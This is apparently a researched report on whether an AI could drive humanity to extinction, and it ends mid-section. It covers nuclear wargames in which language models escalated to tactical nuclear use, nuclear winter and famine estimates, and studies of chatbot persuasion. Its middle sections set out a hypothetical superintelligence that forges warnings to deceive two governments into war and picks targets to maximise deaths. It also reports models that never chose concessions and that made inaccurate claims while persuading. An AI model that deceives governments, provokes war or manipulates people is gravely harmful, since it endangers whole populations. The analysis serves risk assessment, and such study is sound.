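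Payne, who works at King's College London, ran his own, longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a value that the models could not see, from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

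At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Strategic nuclear war occurred in only three games, though press headlines about the 95 percent figure can give the impression that the models nearly always chose to destroy the world. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a random accident, which Payne had included to imitate the confusion of war, raised it to the maximum. The table gives Payne's count of the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

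| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent (both by accident) |

Payne's rules rewarded escalation, which explains at least part of the result. Victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived, so the models had a reason to use nuclear weapons that no real president has. But the rules did not force them to. In a 40-turn game against itself, GPT-5.2 never went further than nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert.

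A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The objection is fair for any conclusion about all-out war, since accidents caused two of the three cases. It is weaker against the finding on tactical weapons, because the models' private reasoning often included reasons for choosing to use those weapons.

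Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. The models also faced no real consequences, and they may have been imitating the Cold War strategists in their training data. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that newer models might behave differently. He calls for larger tournaments and says some of this work is under way.

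Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so his games are mainly useful as evidence about the advice models might give. A president can reject a recommendation, but he may never consider an option that his adviser leaves out. Eight of the 30 options in the games involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. An adviser with the same habits might offer a leader only different degrees of escalation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly through a concession, when President Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

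The models also behaved differently under deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The timed games also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, a real launch decision always has a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in tests without one might give much more aggressive advice in a crisis.

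### A deceiver that could fool both sides

A superintelligence that wanted a nuclear war could exploit several of these weaknesses together. It could plant forged messages, images and reports that agreed with one another and matched what a particular leader already feared. The deception would not have to last long, because a launched missile can't be called back.

A superintelligent AI's greatest advantage might be the ability to deceive two governments at once. Suppose it used a false message to convince Russia that an American attack was likely, and Russia moved its mobile missiles out of their bases and sent more submarines to sea. American satellites would correctly detect these preparations. The United States might then put its own forces on alert, which would seem to prove Russia right. After the first false message, each side's sensors would be detecting real preparations that confirmed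 its fears.

Independent sensors protect mainly against a forged missile warning. They help less in the days before a warning, when leaders are trying to judge what the other side intends.

Direct lines between capitals can help leaders deal with false information. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and because it carries written messages, a faked voice would be no use on it. A denial sent over such a line proves little, since an attacker would send one too. The line is more useful for proposing a step that the other side can check, such as returning bombers to their bases. Direct lines also work only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

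Willingness to wait is probably the best defence, because a president who has resolved not to launch until a nuclear weapon has exploded can believe a forged missile warning and still not start a war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It had no warhead, but Pakistan could not be sure of that while the missile was in the air. Pakistan did not fire back, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly.

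Knowing that AI can forge warnings should also make leaders more patient. In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis was 99 percent likely to be genuine. If the leader put the chance of a false alarm that day at one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, that likelihood would fall to 50 percent. Some leaders might still launch, but the case for waiting would be much stronger.

A deceiver would presumably look for leaders for whom waiting is most dangerous. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive within minutes, and neither has many submarines that could retaliate after a first strike. A war between them would be one of the worst disasters in history, but they have only a few hundred warheads. Russia and the United States own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons, but they have the least reason to launch on a warning alone, because both have submarines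 that would survive an attack.

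## Whether a nuclear war would kill everyone

If an AI started a nuclear war, the countries involved could fire only the warheads they have. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 in total. Heat, blast and the first burst of radiation would kill people near the explosions, and radioactive fallout would kill others, mostly downwind. Smoke from burning cities might then block enough sunlight to cool the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter. Failed harvests and the loss of trade could cause starvation even in countries that were not bombed.

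These dangers differ greatly in scale. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Brian Toon, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, gives rough proportions. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, a toll "approaching the population of the planet". Whether anyone would survive therefore depends mainly on food.

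### Blast, fire and fallout

The Hiroshima bomb had the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons) and burned 13 square kilometres. If the burned area grows in proportion to the energy, a 100-kiloton warhead would burn about 87 square kilometres, and 12,000 of them would burn roughly a million, less than 1 percent of the Earth's land. A much larger share of people would die, because people are concentrated in cities. Xia and colleagues (2022), cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, considered a war in which 4,400 such warheads hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. About 360 million people would die directly, or 4 percent of the world's population today.

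Fallout depends heavily on the height of the explosion. A bomb that explodes near the ground sucks up debris, which falls as highly radioactive dust within about a day. Finer particles travel around the world. Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter modelled 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions on the Russia-Ukraine border and found that about 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material came down in the Southern Hemisphere (Piacente, 2026, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*). But the Russian news site Rambler reports that nobody in a distant country would receive more than 0.9 millisieverts, well below natural background radiation, and that dangerous exposure would be limited to the war zone in the first 48 hours.

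A full-scale war would release hundreds of times more energy than that. Past weapons tests are a better guide to its worldwide fallout. Between 1945 and 1980, governments exploded more than 400 megatons in the atmosphere, about as much as 4,000 of the 100-kiloton warheads. Even at the peak in the early 1960s, their fallout added less than a tenth to the average person's natural radiation dose. The tests took place at remote sites over several decades, so a war would be far worse for people downwind of the targets. Still, fallout alone is very unlikely to reach lethal levels everywhere.

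### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter begins with fires. The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. With enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides, as happened in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden.

The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, making it rise. With less light reaching the ground, the land cools quickly and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Frosts shorten the growing season, harvests fail, and people starve once their stored food runs out.

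Each step depends on something that nobody knows well:

| Step | What decides the outcome | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| War | Number of warheads and how many hit cities | Depends on commanders' choices |
| Fire | Amount of fuel that burns | Concrete, rubble and modern materials may burn poorly |
| Smoke | Share of the fuel that becomes soot | Few measurements of burning cities exist |
| Rise | Share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere | Rain may remove it on the way up |
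| Cooling | How long the soot stays and how much light it blocks | Particles may clump together and fall |
| Harvests | How crops respond to sudden cold | Most research concerns gradual warming |
| Famine | Trade, rationing and changes in farming | Depends on how people behave |

The table follows the sequence in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review the US Congress requested. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next and is relatively large for fires, emissions and human responses. It thought countries were more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the war Xia and colleagues considered.

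### How much soot would rise

The main scientific dispute is about the fires and how high their smoke would rise. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two groups that studied the same war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons. The groups used the same climate model but came to opposite conclusions.

Mills and colleagues (2014), including Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock, assumed that the cities would burn in firestorms. They started their model with 5 million tonnes of soot at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. In the simulation, average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years, and frosts cut the growing season by up to 40 days. The ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, thinned by 20 to 50 percent over populated areas.

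Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming how they would behave. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they report about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, the vast majority of which never rose above the layer of the atmosphere where weather occurs. The effect on global temperatures was small and detectable only for the first five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter. But when they put 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper part of that layer, as Mills and colleagues had, they got similar cooling. The two groups therefore disagree very little about what soot does once it is high enough.

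Robock and colleagues objected that Reisner's team had simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta with too little fuel for a firestorm. By their calculation, the suburb had at most 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre, while a firestorm needs about 4. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes of fire and assumed dry air, so it left out the storm clouds that form above large fires and can carry smoke higher.

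Reisner's team replied with a simulation that had 72 grams of fuel per square centimetre, within the range Toon's group had estimated for Indian and Pakistani cities. Soot rose only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. That increase would bring 3.7 million tonnes to about 22 million, more than four times what Mills and colleagues had assumed. But Reisner's team said their method overstated soot by a factor of 10 to 100, because it turned all the burned fuel into soot. Dividing by those factors leaves 0.2 to 2.2 million tonnes. They added that concrete buildings would collapse into smouldering rubble, and that rain from the storm clouds might remove more soot than the clouds lifted.

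Later work suggests that each side may be partly right about the places it modelled. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, links a model of individual smoke plumes to a global climate model. According to ZME Science, it found that global temperatures would drop by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, but would barely change, if at all, if only suburbs did.

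Wildfires give some support to the idea that soot can rise by itself. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it higher. But the smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than in the small nuclear war that Mills and colleagues modelled.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that university scientists mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories, which stand to benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, tend to doubt it. The Livermore result fits this pattern only partly, and knowing where scientists work doesn't establish how a city would burn. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

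Two studies from 2026 add detail but don't settle whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. Rambler points out that Ranjithkumar and colleagues took the figure of 5 million tonnes from the South Asian scenario without working out how much fuel Eastern Europe contains. In their simulation, temperatures fell by an average of 1 °C across the Northern Hemisphere and by up to 5 °C in Russia, and took about six years to return to normal. Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues found that a fairly small war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia (reported in Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*).

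The Los Alamos study covers only 100 small weapons, so it gives little reassurance about a war with thousands of larger ones. To judge the risk of extinction, it makes sense to assume the pessimists' soot figures are right and consider who would survive.

### How many people would starve

Xia and colleagues combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. The first five rows of the table cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers the war among the major powers.

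| Soot, million tonnes | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

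In the largest case, average temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15 °C. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age. Crop calories fall by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

The last column assumes that international trade in food stops, that people have eaten all the stored food by the end of the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to humans instead. It also assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. The toll could be higher, because no real government could ration so precisely and the model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. It could also be lower, because the model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops, seaweed and other foods that people might turn to, and doesn't account for the food that people who had already died would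 no longer need.

The 5.3 billion people without food are about 80 percent of the 6.7 billion in the study, which used population figures for 2010. The same share of today's 8.2 billion would be 6.5 billion, leaving 1.7 billion people. Subtracting all 360 million direct deaths as well leaves 1.3 billion, though this counts many people twice, because many of those killed directly would otherwise have starved.

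More people would die in the third and fourth years, when harvests would be worst. A tenth of the food that people ate in 2010 would sustain roughly 800 million people if it were shared perfectly. It would not be, and fighting over food would waste some of it and kill people too. But even if only one in a hundred of those 800 million survived, 8 million people would remain, over a thousand times the few thousand that Vermeer of RAND thought could revive the species.

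Survivors would be unevenly spread across countries. China, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99 percent of their food calories in the second year. India, which no bomb hits in this scenario, would lose about two-thirds, so it could still feed several hundred million people. Australia would do much better, because wheat would supply almost half its calories once trade stopped, and its modelled wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Australia and New Zealand would probably both receive many refugees.

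Some coastal communities could live largely on fish. Wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of humanity's calories, too little to prevent a global famine but enough to feed about 40 million people entirely. The plankton these fish depend on would grow 37 percent less in the largest case, a much smaller decline than that of crops.

### RAND's verdict on nuclear war

RAND's researchers assumed a worse case than any of these wars, in which an AI fires every warhead in the world. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter together would "most likely" still not cause extinction. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most flammable material, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate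 all the usable farmland.

Crops and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, so to poison all of that land, each of the world's 12,000 warheads would have to poison about 4,000 square kilometres. An AI also could not fire them all at short notice, because thousands are in storage or waiting to be dismantled.

One estimate puts the soot from the asteroid impact at 15,000 million tonnes, a hundred times the largest amount in the famine study. But a hundredth of the soot could block much more than a hundredth as much sunlight, because the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, as the National Academies note. The asteroid also wiped out about three-quarters of known species, so it is not very reassuring that a nuclear war would produce less soot.

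It is unclear whether even an impact of that size would kill every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites some researchers who think some populations would survive and others who think extinction would be likely. Humans have stored grain, fuel, fishing boats and warm clothes, which the animals that died 66 million years ago lacked. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees with RAND that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that it would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

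### What the models may have missed

Nobody has tested these models against an event of this size. Xia and colleagues ran the largest case only once, with one climate model. The National Academies found too little research on sudden cooling and noted that the models of ocean life assume conditions close to today's. The death toll would be higher if plankton or crops are more fragile than in the models, but it could be lower if less soot rises.

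People who survived the cold would also face stronger ultraviolet light, polluted water and epidemics at the same time, with few doctors or drugs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down food, water and power systems far from the explosions and overwhelm governments when people most need their help. Famine estimates that count only lost harvests may therefore be much too low.

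But these estimates fall far short of extinction. Suppose 1.3 billion people survived the war and the first two years after it. If each further disaster killed 90 percent of those left, it would take five in a row to reduce the population to 13,000, and a sixth to reduce it to 1,300. Each disaster would have to reach and kill people who had survived the earlier ones and who would probably be among the most isolated or best supplied.

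### Small groups, islands and recovery

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of surviving for a long time. Its size depends on how long the group must last and what dangers it faces. An old rule of thumb is 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety over the long term. The total population would have to be larger, since some people are too old or too young to have children and some families die out. Vermeer's figure of a few thousand is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee survival.

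Small, isolated populations have sometimes grown and sometimes died out. The first settlers of New Zealand probably numbered no more than several hundred, and their descendants numbered around 100,000 when Captain Cook arrived in 1769. The Norse colony in Greenland had a few thousand people at its height but disappeared in the fifteenth century, after the climate cooled and trade with Europe declined. Some of its people may have left, which survivors of a worldwide disaster could not do.

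Islands are promising refuges because the surrounding sea moderates the cold, provides fish and keeps out many hungry or infected people. Their main weakness is that they depend on imports. New Zealand produces far more food than its people eat, but without foreign fuel, machine parts and medicines, its farmers would have to work differently. A bunker can hold fuel and medicine for a few years, but its occupants eventually need land they can farm.

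Having many separate refuges makes human survival much more likely. If 100 isolated communities each had a 90 percent chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 38,000. In practice their fates would be linked, because the same cold and damaged ozone layer would affect them all, but a fishing community in Chile and a herding community in East Africa would not fail for exactly the same reasons.

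Survivors could avoid extinction by farming and fishing, without rebuilding modern civilisation. Rebuilding industry would be harder because earlier generations have used much of the easily reached coal and oil, although ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal.

### If an AI chose the targets

An AI that wanted to kill as many people as possible would prefer to target cities, whereas a military plan assigns many warheads to missile silos and bases. It would also have no reason to spare Australia, New Zealand or India. Attacks there would kill many of the people who survive in the famine study and wreck the ports and governments that might support a recovery.

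More warheads on cities would also mean more soot. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 12,000 warheads would produce about 400 million tonnes instead of 150 million. The true figure would probably be lower, because the places with the most fuel would burn first. Even 400 million tonnes is less than a thirtieth of the asteroid estimate. Well over a billion people live in the countryside, in far too many villages to attack one by one. By choosing the targets, the AI could plausibly raise the toll from 80 percent of humanity to well over 90 percent, but cold and hunger would still have to kill everyone else.

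To choose the targets, the AI would also have to command the arsenals of several countries at once. If it only provoked a war with a forged warning, each country's military would fire at the targets it had already planned to hit.

A nuclear arsenal would also be of little use against the last survivors. Once the warheads were gone, the AI could not easily make more, because the war would have destroyed many of the factories and power stations it needed. Unless the AI had another way to kill the survivors, extinction would depend on nuclear winter reaching everywhere they lived.

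## What mass misinformation can and cannot do to a population

Deceiving a president for ten minutes might start a nuclear war. To kill through mass misinformation, an AI would have to reach millions of people, most of whom are busy with other things, and convince enough of them to act in ways that cause deaths. Unlike a bomb, a false story kills only through what its believers do, such as picking up a weapon, refusing a medicine or abandoning a job that others depend on.

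### How false beliefs have led to deaths

In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM falsely claimed that the Tutsi minority was preparing to slaughter the Hutu majority, and urged its listeners to attack first. The genocide that year killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about 100 days. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10 percent of participation in the violence, or some 50,000 perpetrators. Other scholars doubt that the effect was so large. Even by his estimate, most participation had other causes. The main one was the soldiers, militias and officials who organised the killing, and hatred rarely leads to deaths on this scale without such people.

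Mass killing driven by hatred also tends to leave survivors, because the killers intend to live. Roughly nine in ten Rwandans survived, and the genocide ended when a rebel army defeated the government. Even if an AI turned every group in the world against its neighbours, the winners of each conflict would still be alive.

False beliefs can make an epidemic deadlier by depriving people of protection from the disease. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government held back antiretroviral drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, or about 0.7 percent of the population. Many ordinary South Africans campaigned for the drugs, so the harm came from false beliefs among a few powerful people rather than from a misled public.

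How deadly the disease is also limits the death toll. If it kills 1 in 100 of the people it infects, persuading everybody to refuse a vaccine can't kill many more than 1 in 100 people, unless the sick overwhelm the hospitals. An AI would need a far deadlier disease to come close to causing extinction.

False claims can also bring down a government. In the mid-1990s, about two-thirds of Albanians put money into pyramid schemes, companies that claimed to earn high profits but paid old investors with new investors' deposits. At their peak, the companies owed almost half the country's annual output. After they collapsed in 1997 and Albanians lost their savings, rioters looted army depots, the government lost control, and some 2,000 people died. Far fewer would have died without the looted guns.

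Italy then led a force of about 7,000 foreign soldiers into Albania, and voters elected a new government that summer. If trust collapsed everywhere at once, no outside force could come. But farmers would still know how to grow food, and villagers can organise themselves without believing anything they hear from the capital.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

None of these cases needed AI. The worry is that AI could produce such beliefs on demand, and researchers have begun to measure how well it changes minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again.

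Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Telling them to provide information made them 27 percent more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point. Training mattered more. The researchers built a program to predict which of several possible replies would be most convincing, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial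 model. Safeguards at the big AI companies would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

As persuasion rose, accuracy fell. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 percent of claims were false or misleading, about twice the average. Lying didn't seem to help in itself, because a model told to invent facts became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

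A second set of experiments, by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with skilled humans. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The control group in the table chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

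| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Letting the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place did not close the gap. But when the AI had to write about 50 words at a time and take about 90 seconds over each reply, as the debaters did, it only tied with them. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. So the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write, and much less from any special insight into people.

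In the last experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to think a persuader had lied to them when much of what it said was inaccurate as when little of it was.

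### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on donations after four and a half months.

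Fading would matter little to an AI trying to start a riot next week or get one person to commit a single act, but a great deal to one that needed millions of people to refuse medicine or hate their neighbours for years. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but nobody has tested this properly.

All these participants had volunteered for a paid study, whereas real voters can leave the chat. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. Including the cost of getting people's attention, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But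 campaigners would find it much harder to reach millions of people through chatbots, because people have to agree to a conversation, while an advertisement can interrupt a football match they are watching.

That limit may weaken as people get used to asking chatbots about everything. A company that controlled a popular assistant, or an AI that had taken one over, would already have an audience.

### The case that the danger is overstated

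*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits the spread of falsehood more than supply does. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read, and most of them go unnoticed. The average user sees very little misinformation. A small, active group consumes most of it, largely because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. If AI multiplies the supply, people will not have more time to read it. AI can also improve honest journalism. Because reliable news is so much more common, Simon and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

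They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with a competitive press. Their argument also applies less well to chatbots than to false articles. They set aside the possibility of AI forming relationships with people and then misleading them, calling it entirely speculative. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have started talking to chatbots every week, and the experiments have shown that conversation persuades better than a written message.

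*Don't Panic Yet*, a follow-up on AI and elections, adds evidence that mass persuasion is hard by any method. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale, even if AI is widely used.

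AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in a 2026 preprint, Costello and colleagues report that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

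The same skill can therefore serve either purpose, depending on who gives the instructions. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the fake themselves.

### What happened in recent elections

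Elections are a rough test of misinformation outside the laboratory, since people with money and a motive routinely try to mislead voters. In Moldova's September 2025 election, the governing pro-European party kept its majority despite a large Russian disinformation campaign.

Hungary's election of April 2026 was a harder test because the government controlled much of the media. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, falsely claimed that its opponents would bring back conscription and send young Hungarians to fight in Ukraine, but the opposition won two-thirds of the seats. *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) reports that the share of Hungarians who felt threatened by war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Voters cared more about prices, public services and corruption, which they could judge from their own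 experience.

Similar claims had worked four years earlier. Krekó told Teczár (2026), in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front. A false story can evidently convince most voters in one election and then stop working, and Krekó was surprised by how quickly this one did.

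In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to fool anyone. Foreign operations struggled to find an audience, and three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from one another.

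An election has no control group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* (Fülöp and Teczár, 2026) makes the same point about Hungary, where Fülöp and Teczár think nobody can prove whether disinformation decided the result. Some covert operations may also remain undiscovered. Still, the results count against the idea that whoever produces the most convincing fakes can steer a country at will. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence could not do so, because it would presumably use more effective propaganda than these campaigns did.

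### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best humans, it already exists, at least in text. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people, and none clearly outperformed the AI. Nobody has observed an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, a much stronger ability that stories about AI takeover often assume.

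One good reason to expect a ceiling is how fast people read. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, so a typical six-turn conversation gave people nearly 1,800 words to read. Reading that much takes about seven minutes, and the conversations lasted about 14. Ten times as many claims would take more than an hour to read, and most people would stop before the end.

Bigger models also bring modest gains. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. If that trend held, a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points. Better training methods have already improved on this trend and could do so again.

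People are also harder to persuade on questions they care about. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. That is less than half the average shift on policy questions in the Science study, though the two studies used different methods. People would presumably resist a request to give up their children's medicine or attack a neighbour much more than a request for part of a £1 bonus.

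The argument against a ceiling is that these experiments allowed only a short exchange of text between strangers. A superintelligence could befriend a lonely person over several years, imitate the voices of people they trust, forge the evidence they would use to check its claims, and offer money or make threats. Human leaders have sometimes gained extreme power over their followers with fewer tools. In 1978, the preacher Jim Jones ordered a mass murder and suicide at Jonestown in Guyana, where more than 900 people died.

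Jones had moved his followers to Jonestown, a remote settlement with armed guards. About a third of the dead were children, who had no choice. Most members of his church were elsewhere and did not kill themselves. Jonestown shows that a few people can fall under almost total control if somebody also controls where they live and whom they meet. It doesn't show that words alone could do this to a free population. The limit on what persuasion can achieve is probably low for most people and most requests, but very high for some people in some circumstances.

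### Persuading everyone

To cause extinction through misinformation alone, without weapons, disease or hunger, an AI would have to persuade almost everyone to die or to stop having children. If it succeeded with 99.99 percent of the world's people, about 820,000 would remain. In the 2026 experiments, the AI persuaded 48 percent of the people who had opposed its position on ordinary policy questions, under nearly ideal conditions.

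Many people would never hear the message. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Radio and neighbours would carry some falsehoods to them, but an AI could not hold a long conversation with each of them.

Each deadly lie would also leave the population more suspicious of the next. The survivors would be people who had never heard the lie or had not been convinced, and they would have seen what happened to those who believed it. Scepticism would not protect people from malware or nuclear winter, because sceptics need food and water as much as anyone else. Misinformation is therefore the weakest of the three as a direct cause of extinction.

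Experts who rank false information among the gravest AI risks usually have harms other than extinction in mind. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years, and the experts rated false information among the five most severe. But a catastrophe in the survey could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions, and false information was not one of them.

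### Persuading a few people to help

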